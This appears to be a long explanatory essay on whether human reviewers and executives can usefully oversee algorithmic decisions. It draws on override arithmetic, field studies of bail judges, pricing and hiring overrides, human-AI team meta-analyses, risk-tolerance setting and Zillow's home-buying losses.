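Its most useful example comes from airport security. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert and produces a detection rate. A lender could do the same by mixing old applications, with known outcomes and deliberately wrong scores, into the ones its officers review. If officers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, the executive knows that review is a weak safeguard.

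Green agrees that design could improve oversight and says how much it could help is an open empirical question. He doubts it could solve the whole problem, partly because even perfect reviewers would only make an unjust system run more smoothly.

### What a reviewer provides besides accuracy

Other defenders think the sceptics are wrong to judge oversight by its effect on accuracy. They think treating people with dignity includes letting them contest a decision before a person who can change it, even if such hearings do not improve the model's average accuracy. A refused applicant, for example, may want to tell somebody that the missed payments on her record belong to a stranger with the same name. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may reflect a similar choice to accept some human error in order to preserve human autonomy.

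Studies of accuracy can't refute this reply, but it justifies less than lawmakers sometimes want it to. If one in ten of the 950 wrongly refused applicants appealed, and officers decided every appeal correctly, 855 people would still lack a loan they would have repaid. Green adds that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that a correction may come too late to prevent the harm. A lender may owe its customers a hearing, but it can't rely on hearings as its main protection against a bad model.

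Defenders also say that oversight gives the public somebody to hold accountable. The moral crumple zone seriously weakens this argument, because the person easiest to name often has the least control. Naming the executive who approved the model would provide much better accountability. British rules similarly require banks to name an executive responsible for model risk in general.

### Which of these claims are empirical

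| Claim | Kind of claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss many of a model's errors | Empirical | Trials on cases with known answers |
| Overrides do more harm than good | Partly empirical | Outcomes after overrides, and a decision about how much each error matters |
| Oversight rules lead organisations to adopt worse models | Empirical | A comparison of adoption with and without such rules |
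| Front-line staff take the blame for failures | Empirical | Records of whom organisations punished |
| People have a right to a human hearing | Moral | Argument, though evidence can show whether the hearing is genuine |

Researchers have tested the claim about missed errors far more than the claim about adoption, for which Green relies mainly on cases such as the Wisconsin ruling. The court's reasoning shows that its confidence in judges made COMPAS easier to accept, but not that it would have banned the tool without that confidence. Courts and agencies that want cheaper or more consistent decisions may adopt flawed algorithms even without a promise of human oversight.

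## Can managers and reviewers tell when a model is wrong?

A reviewer can catch most of a model's mistakes and still increase the total number of errors. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 60 of the wrong answers but also reverses 20% of the 900 right ones, which creates 180 new errors. With the 40 errors the reviewer missed, the total rises from 100 to 220.

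This reviewer does better than chance. They are three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, and they can show a manager 60 errors they caught. An organisation that hears about those 60 but never checks the other 180 overrides, where the model was right, will think the review is working.

### How selective a reviewer has to be

Write e for the model's error rate, h for the share of wrong answers the reviewer reverses, and f for the share of right answers the reviewer reverses. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if they correct more than they create:

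e × h > (1 − e) × f.

Dividing both sides by e × f gives

h ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e.

When the model is wrong 10% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so the reviewer must reverse wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones to improve accuracy. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors must reverse fewer than 6.7% of the right answers.

The same reviewer would be useful with a worse model. If the model got 300 cases wrong, the reviewer would correct 180 of those errors and create 140 new ones, reducing the total to 260. With a model that errs 2% of the time, the required ratio is 49. If a lender improves its model and its reviewers work as before, they may therefore start to create more errors than they correct.

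Put more simply, this condition requires more than half of all overrides to be right. In the first example, only 60 of 240 were. An executive can check this from the outcomes of a sample of overrides, without knowing how many errors the reviewer missed.

The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that in each of the 1,000 answers the model clears a patient of a disease, and that missing a case is as bad as five needless follow-up tests. The 60 corrections then prevent as much harm as 300 needless tests would cause, while the 180 new errors lead to only 180 such tests, so the reviewer does more good than harm. The required ratio falls from 9 to 1.8.

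### Spotting errors and being ready to object

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity (how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their response bias (how readily they object), whereas an override rate mixes the two.

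In a simple model of review, the reviewer finds each output suspicious to some degree and objects when the suspicion passes a certain level. Wrong outputs are more suspicious on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look normal. If the reviewer lowers the level, they catch more errors but also object to more right answers.

In the standard version of the theory, a reviewer's suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones. For the reviewer in the example, the centres of the two curves are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. This reviewer does best by objecting only when an output is more likely to be wrong than right. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer should therefore hardly ever object, reversing about 7 of the wrong outputs and 5 of the 900 right ones. That reduces errors from 100 to about 98. A reviewer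 with twice the sensitivity could correct about 54 errors and create 16, reducing the total to about 62.

Telling reviewers to challenge the model more often only changes how willing they are to object. Small changes in their circumstances can do the same. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common, probably because it would shield the judge from some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

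### Managers who change prices

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

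A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, but a merchant may know that a popular car is about to come out of warranty and that independent garages will soon want its brake pads. For an older part, the sales records probably contain most of what the merchant knows. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research on forecasting at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions uncertain, and could make them worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

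*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two much larger experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer that employs three of the four researchers. Every week, an algorithm sets each product's discount separately for each country. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range, can then lower the price further. They may know about a trend that hasn't reached the sales data, but they apply the same discount in every country. A second group of managers approves the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country.

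The first experiment covered about 32,900 products in 12 countries. Zalando's software had predicted how each proposed override would affect profit margins, and the researchers selected the half with the worst predicted effects. For 15 days they blocked some of these overrides at random and let the others through, without telling the category managers. Blocking raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but raised profit by 237%.

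Those results can both be true because a higher price can reduce revenue and still raise profit. Suppose a coat costs the shop €60. Selling 100 coats at €62 brings in €6,200 and a profit of €200, while selling 35 at €80 brings in €2,800 and a profit of €700. Profits with the overrides in place were also probably small, which would help explain the large percentage. When the products were ranked by the software's predictions and split in half, one half made a loss overall.

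The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and this time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Among the products that managers had wanted to reprice, revenue fell by 38%, with no statistically significant effect on profit overall. Blocking the overrides that the software had rated in the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, although that increase could be due to chance.

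So Zalando could tell good overrides from bad ones, to some extent, before they took effect. A company with such a filter can allow some of its managers' overrides instead of trusting or banning them all. But the filter relies on the algorithm's own forecasts, so it might block an override from a manager who has noticed something those forecasts miss completely.

Oddly, the algorithm's own forecasts also sometimes predict better results from a manager's price than from the algorithm's. Huelden and colleagues think this happens because Zalando's safety limits restrict how far the algorithm can move a price in one week. Managers can exceed those limits. Some of the best overrides may therefore have worked because a manager allowed a discount that the algorithm would have set without the limits.

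### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring managers may have better reasons to overrule a model because they meet the applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job and introduced an online test rating applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. Staff turnover was a serious problem, as half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

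After the test was introduced, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they noticed something valuable, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

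Exceptions also removed much of the test's benefit. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

The study was observational, and its data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored them. The pattern held, however, in months with at least as many green applicants as hires, when this should have happened less often. The researchers also followed applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Where the firms recorded output per hour,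 the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

### One judge in ten

A bail judge who overrules an algorithm may be stricter than its designers rather than worse at predicting risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) separated these two explanations. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

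The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did, but was stricter than its designers, would therefore match it exactly.

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the researchers couldn't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. A lender has the same problem when it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the most lenient judges released many people of the kind that others detained. The researchers used what happened in those cases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

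On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. When judges overrode the algorithm, an estimated 90% did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts, including race. The two groups objected about equally often, and to similar kinds of defendant as far as the algorithm's inputs showed. They had similar years of experience and similar politics, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

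Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows that their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points. The better judges' rate showed no such fall.

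It is hard to identify the best tenth of reviewers so that only they can override the model. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about six of the 62 judges beat the algorithm, but they cannot reliably name them. Even with about 600 cases per judge, they say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well any individual judge performed. Few loan officers will have a longer record of decisions with known outcomes.

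The judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. Judges who held longer conversations might do better, but they would also pick up more of the irrelevant details that misled weaker judges.

### A glitch that staff could see past

The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County had better information, and Green treats them as an exception to his case against human oversight. From August 2016, an algorithm gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for calls about possible abuse or neglect. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the algorithm wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values, which made some scores too low and others too high.

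De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to test whether staff followed the wrong scores. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the rest. The staff had noticed real danger that the displayed scores understated.

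Staff did less well with false alarms. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They dropped 34% of all cases with the label and 43% of those that had it by mistake. At those rates, they would have overruled more wrong labels than correct ones only if more than about 40% of the labels were wrong. But correcting miscalculated scores wasn't their only task. The score was one consideration among several, and even a correctly calculated score could be a poor reason to investigate a family.

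De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons for the staff's success. The staff could look up the original records, which were still correct, and they had done the job for years without a score. New recruits who have only worked with the tool may lack that experience.

The errors were also unusually easy to see. A careful person can tell that something is wrong when a database shows no previous referrals and the file on the next screen lists four. But a model can also have all the facts right and still give a low score to a family in which a child later comes to harm, and a reviewer can't catch that by checking another screen.

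### Unfairness that no single file reveals

Some errors are hard for reviewers to notice even when they look for them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated.

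Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Advice from the fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but not nationality bias. In interviews and workshops, many said they put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

One reason may be that this kind of discrimination often can't be seen in a single case. Suppose a system shortlists 50% of qualified men and 40% of equally qualified women. Because it also rejects half of the qualified men, a qualified woman's rejection doesn't look wrong on its own. Of 1,000 qualified women, about 100 are rejected who would have been shortlisted as men, but a reviewer can't tell which ones. The problem is obvious to anyone who compares the two percentages.

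### People and machines together

The field studies cover a handful of workplaces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone and how well the two performed together. To compare different tasks, it divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the results.

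People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The shortfall was 0.27 for tasks that required a choice between fixed options, as most model oversight does.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

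| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, Bainbridge was right to worry about operators who check a machine that outperforms them, because people are least able to correct a machine on tasks it does better than they do.

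An update has not confirmed earlier signs that the problem might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023. The update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, all about generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse, by 0.35, than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

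AI agents searched for papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the update may contain mistakes. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, though those studies may also have differed in other ways.

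Even a perfect way of sharing decisions between people and a model might achieve little if people are rarely right when the model is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 420 people questions that tested knowledge, reading and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered 68.9% correctly. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Someone who always knew whose answer to use would have scored about 78%, but the best method the researchers tried, which relied on each side's confidence, scored 69.3%. The model's confidence was about the same whether or not its answer was correct.

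They then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Nearly all of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A stronger model would presumably make even fewer errors for people to catch.

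### How much a person has to know

Overrides tend to help when the person has relevant information that the model lacks. Merchants had it for new car parts, and child-welfare staff had it when the algorithm was reading zeros. A few bail judges seem to have found it in the notes on mental health and money, which all their colleagues could also read. The person must also know how much weight to give that information, and most judges seem to have got that wrong.

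The loan example shows how strong the evidence must be. Approving a flagged applicant is profitable only if the risk of default is below about 9%, but the average risk for that group is 30%. For an applicant at that average risk, the loan officer needs evidence that lowers the odds of default from 3:7 to 1:10, a reduction by a factor of about 4.3. Suppose the evidence is a letter confirming a new job. Among applicants with this score, such letters must be at least 4.3 times as common among those who would repay as among those who would default. If 40% of those who would repay could produce one, no more than about 9% of those who would default could.

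For an applicant whose risk is 12%, just above the cut-off, evidence only 1.4 times as common among good customers as among bad ones would be enough to bring the risk below it. To make good use of its officers, a lender should therefore send them the close cases, together with documents the model did not use. It gains little by asking them to reread the file of someone with a 60% risk.

Differences in information can't explain every result. Zalando's category managers knew a lot about fashion, but when they set one price for every country, they discarded what the algorithm had learned about each. Some hiring managers probably noticed promising applicants with red scores, but they may also have hired people because they liked them. A rule that allows overrides lets managers act on both their information and their biases.

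### From line managers to executives

None of these studies tested executives deciding whether to approve or withdraw a model. The closest subjects were perhaps the managers at Zara, the fashion chain, who each set clearance prices for a whole country. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that a pricing tool raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but that managers ignored its advice too often once Zara introduced it widely in 2010. Managers had always watched how quickly stock was selling, and they kept doing so although their goal was revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week the stock would take to sell out made them 2.3% more likely to reject the tool's price.

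Zara first added the expected revenue to the screen, which made no significant difference. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether the figure was good. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Executives who are given a model's accuracy with nothing to compare it with are in much the same position as Zara's managers after the first change.

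Accountability may not make executives more accurate either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their old habits, and misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny had made them more cautious but no better at predicting. An executive who fears a newspaper story may stop a good model after one terrible case, much as the weaker judges detained harmless people after hearing about a violent case.

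The override arithmetic also applies when executives overrule their specialists. If validators reach the right verdict on 90% of models, an executive must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one to improve on their decisions, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. It would be almost impossible to find out whether an executive is that good. About 600 cases were too few to assess one judge reliably, and an executive who approves 20 models a year would need 30 years to make that many decisions.

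But executives have some advantages over a loan officer with a single file. They can compare results across groups, where they would see the unfairness that the human-resources staff and bankers missed. They can also test whether reviewers help, without judging any case themselves, by ordering a trial like Zalando's, in which the company blocks a random sample of overrides and compares profits.

Executives may also know things about the future that are not in the training data. A chief executive who has decided to start lending through car dealers next spring knows that the applicants will change before any monitoring report can show it. This is more like the merchant's knowledge of a new car part than the judge's hunch about a defendant. The executive has good reason to restrict the model to existing customers until the first results come in, and can do so without first finding a wrong score.

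## Can executives say how much model risk is acceptable?

An executive who knows exactly how often a model is wrong still has to decide what error rate is acceptable. British supervisors expect bank boards to set an appetite for model risk. It is easier to agree on a description such as "low" than on a number, and most of the firms the supervisors met in 2025 had no numerical limits in their monitoring policies.

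Suppose a bank uses a model to freeze accounts that show signs of fraud, and the board declares a "low appetite for model risk". Nobody at the bank will object, because the statement sets no limit on the model's errors. If the model wrongly freezes 1,000 accounts in March, its manager can call that low for a bank with a million customers, while a director whose sister couldn't pay her rent because her account was frozen can call it far too high. The board's statement doesn't help them settle the disagreement.

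### What a usable limit contains

A risk tolerance is a limit on one model or decision. It should be precise enough that people who disagree about the model can still agree on whether the bank has broken the limit. For the account-freezing model, the board might accept at most 2% wrongful freezes a month, with none lasting more than 48 hours, and have the software suspend the model at 3%.

| Part of the tolerance | For the account-freezing model |
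|---|---|
| Harm | An honest customer can't get at their money |
| Measure | Accounts the model froze and investigators later cleared, as a share of all accounts it screened |
| Limit | 2%, with no wrongful freeze longer than 48 hours |
| Period | The past 30 days, updated daily |
| Who bears it | Customers, with separate figures for groups such as recent migrants |
| On a breach | Above 2%, the manager reports to the risk committee; at 3%, the software suspends the model and the bank returns to its older fraud rules |

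Executives need to take the most care over what the limit measures. Suppose a bank's model screens 50,000 accounts a month and freezes 2,500 of them. A limit of 2% of screened accounts would allow 1,000 wrongful freezes a month, while a limit of 2% of freezes would allow only 50. A board that approves "2% wrongful freezes" without asking what the 2% is a share of could misjudge how many it is allowing by a factor of 20.

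The bank must pay for enough investigators to meet the 48-hour rule. Nobody knows which freezes are wrongful until an investigator has looked, so the bank must investigate or lift all 2,500 in time, about 83 a day. If each investigator can handle ten a day, the bank needs at least nine on duty every day, including weekends.

The limit also has to suit the number of cases. With 50,000 accounts, a model with a true rate of 2% would almost never reach 3% by chance. In a small division that screened only 500 accounts a month, the same model would reach 3% by chance in about 8% of months. The bank could measure that division over a longer period, but it would then notice real problems later.

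An average can hide who bears the harm. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 accounts belong to recent migrants, who often send money abroad, and the model wrongly freezes 600 of their accounts and 400 others. The overall rate is 2%, so the bank is within its limit, but the rate is 12% for the migrants and 0.9% for everyone else.

The board still needs a reason to choose 2% rather than 1% or 4%. Directors who can't judge a percentage in the abstract may find a comparison easier. Suppose the data scientists estimate that going from 1% to 2% would stop another 150 thefts a month, averaging £2,000 each, but would also cause 500 more wrongful freezes. The directors, who may well disagree, then have to decide whether they would lock ten honest customers out of their accounts for up to two days to prevent three thefts.

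### How executives think about risk

Executives don't seem to reason like this by habit. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) reviewed research on managers and concluded that they were "quite insensitive" to estimates of how likely each outcome was and were influenced more by critical performance targets. In *Risk Taking*, Shapira later surveyed 700 managers and found that they imagined scenarios rather than estimating probabilities and were strongly influenced by the wish to avoid particularly dangerous results.

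These studies are decades old, and managers may not decide in the way they describe. If the findings still hold, a "0.2% probability of severe loss" in a report may not concern a board, while a description of 1,000 customers locked out of their accounts will. The findings also give some support to numerical limits, because managers pay attention to targets. But a team that meets its limit with a 1.9% rate may see no reason to improve.

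Executives who do estimate probabilities tend to be much too confident. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed ten years of forecasts in which finance chiefs gave a range that was supposed to contain the future stock market return 80% of the time. The actual return fell within the range in 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts. The ranges were least reliable when markets were most uncertain, and executives who were overconfident about the market were similarly overconfident about their own firms.

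The ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide, if returns follow a bell curve and the ranges had the right midpoint. Suppose a finance chief expects a model to cause losses of between £400,000 and £600,000 next year. Making that range 2.7 times as wide gives about £230,000 to £770,000, so a board that had set aside £600,000 might want to reconsider that amount.

Experience helps a little. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) followed individual finance chiefs over 12 years and found that they widened their forecast ranges after a miss, though not by enough. Their central forecasts were right on average. A board can therefore take a finance chief's best guess seriously while doubting the range around it.

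Colleagues also disagree more than they realise. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. If trained people in one firm differ that much about a premium, directors probably differ at least as much about what "low" means. A chair could check this in five minutes by asking each director to write down an acceptable number of wrongful freezes before anyone speaks.

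### Asking a chatbot or a colleague

A board needs a forecast of losses to set a limit on them, and an executive who doubts a forecast can now ask an AI system for a second opinion. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and everyone made a new forecast.

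In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the executives who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' new forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their original ones, while the peer groups' new forecasts were more accurate.

The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds because it comes from one stock in one month. All the participants forecast the same price, so a group whose forecasts moved towards it by luck would seem to have better judgement. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply that month, the same conversations might have made the ChatGPT users more accurate and the peer groups less accurate. The version of ChatGPT they used also had no live market data, which current assistants can look up.

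The changes in optimism and confidence don't depend on what the share price did. People were more likely to give forecasts with decimals after consulting ChatGPT and less likely to after talking to peers. The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but this is a crude measure because someone may simply copy the decimals from a screen.

Research on the models themselves makes the optimism more believable. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models forecast short-term stock returns from past ones. The models expected trends to continue, although individual stocks tend to reverse, and their confidence ranges were too narrow. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Green, reports that changing the prompt reduced the reliance on past trends only modestly. A finance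 chief whose ranges are too narrow could therefore be checking them with a tool that has the same fault. Newer models may be better, and a firm can find out by tracking how accurate their forecasts are. Directors lose little by debating a forecast among themselves, even when a chatbot has already supplied one.

### Zillow's limit

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, did set a numerical limit. In 2018 it began buying homes for cash, renovating them and reselling them. To make an offer, it had to predict what the home would sell for three to six months later.

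On Zillow's earnings call of 2 November 2021, the chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company had never wanted to bet on house prices. It had publicly committed to keeping its average result per home within two percentage points of breaking even. At the company's average sale price that year, $388,000, that allowed an average profit or loss of up to about $7,800 per home.

In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made 5.76%, nearly three times the upper limit. This was good for shareholders, but it meant the forecasts were badly wrong. The finance chief, Allen Parker, said on the earnings call that house prices had risen faster than the models had predicted. The company had also decided to buy homes faster after a good first quarter.

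In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). House prices were still rising, but much more slowly, and Zillow had agreed to pay more than it could expect to get back. Fortune (2022) describes one home that Zillow bought for $350,000, relisted at $366,000 and sold three months later for $329,000, a loss of $21,000 before other costs.

On 18 October Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later the board decided to close the business, and Zillow announced a $304 million write-down on homes it had overpaid for. It expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, shows write-downs of $407.9 million for all of 2021 and a pre-tax loss of $881.5 million in the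 part of the company that bought and sold homes.

### A bad model or too many homes

Barton blamed the forecasts, which were poor and whose errors had varied far more than the company had thought possible. But a forecasting error costs more when the company owns more homes, and management decided how many to own.

Zillow's published estimates of home values had a median error of 7.26% for homes not on the market, so half were off by more than that. Errors on individual homes needn't ruin a company that buys many homes, because overpayments and underpayments partly cancel. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the average error across 9,680 homes would be only about 0.1%.

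An error in the forecast for the whole market doesn't cancel out this way, because it affects every home in the same direction. At $388,000 each, 9,680 homes are worth about $3.75 billion, and a forecast 5% too high would cost almost $190 million. On 1,000 homes, the same error would cost about $19 million.

Even the errors on individual homes probably didn't cancel out completely. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow, and owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. The company would therefore have bought more of the homes it overvalued than of those it undervalued. The published median error can't show this because it isn't calculated separately for the homes whose owners accepted.

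Barton stopped mainly because of the company's exposure. He thought it could fix its forecasts in most places. But the business needed to be much larger to make steady profits, and at 10 or 20 times its size, another forecasting failure might endanger the whole company. An executive can reach that conclusion without knowing how the pricing model works.

Investors who sued Zillow give a less favourable account, which appears in lower-court orders attached to the company's petition to the Supreme Court (Zillow, 2026). They allege that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and used a programme called "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Managers, they say, raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand.

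If that is right, part of the loss came from people overriding the model. The investors put the write-downs at up to $569 million on nearly 18,000 homes, or about $32,000 each, roughly 8% of the average sale price. An extra 7% on every offer would explain most of that, but the orders don't include the average increase. Raising offers may also have been sensible while the algorithm lagged behind a rising market, but it became expensive when the market slowed and the company kept buying.

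No court has tried these claims. Zillow agreed in October 2026 to settle the investor lawsuit for $212.5 million, subject to a court's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

By Zillow's own account, the forecasts failed first, but management's decision to grow turned a forecasting problem into a huge loss. Zillow had a limit that specified a number, a measure and a period, and its second-quarter result was far outside it. Barton mentioned no action that such a result would trigger. A rule that halved purchases whenever the result was more than two points from breakeven, in either direction, would have slowed the buying that summer, though few executives would like enforcing it after such a good quarter.

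### Risk that falls on other people

Most of Zillow's losses fell on its shareholders, who had chosen to invest and could sell their shares, but the employees who lost their jobs had less choice. Fortune argues that Zillow also probably helped to push up home prices and often outbid people looking for a home, although the company disputes that it was competing with them. Either way, the two-point limit measured only the effect on Zillow.

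The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk tolerance in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, but deliberately prescribes no level. It expects organisations to follow any rules their sector has and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. If severe harm is already happening or there is a risk of catastrophe, NIST wants them to safely stop developing and using the system until they can manage the risk.

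NIST's definition suits Zillow's investment better than it suits the account-freezing model. The bank can be ready to "bear" 1,000 wrongful freezes a month because its customers bear most of the harm. NIST recognises that the risks left after precautions fall on users and communities, and it wants organisations to document them. But documenting a risk doesn't give the people who face it any say in the decision to accept it.

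Executives can reasonably reply that every business imposes some risk on others. A bus company can't ask each pedestrian for permission, and nobody could run a fraud check if everyone it might affect had a veto. No legislature could set an error rate for every model in every bank, and the people who run a system usually know the most about it.

This is a good argument for letting executives make many of these decisions, but it works better for some harms than for others. A customer whose account the bank wrongly freezes this year may avoid a theft next year because of the same model. Someone who didn't know in advance which would happen to them could sensibly accept the risk of a freeze in return for the protection. The argument fails for a migrant whose account is frozen every time she sends money home, because she is repeatedly harmed to protect other people. It also fails for most of the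 950 good customers who are refused loans because of the loan model. They get nothing in return, while the lender avoids defaults and other borrowers may get cheaper loans.

Executives shouldn't have the only say over acceptable risk when the people harmed gain little. The law already removes some choices from them: a lender's board can't decide to tolerate a certain number of refusals based on race, however profitable that might be. Regulators are most useful where a firm gains from choosing a lax number, as banks did when they estimated their own capital needs, and where customers can't see the errors or go elsewhere. There is a strong case for requiring outside approval before a system goes live if it could cause harms that compensation can't put right, such as death or serious injury.

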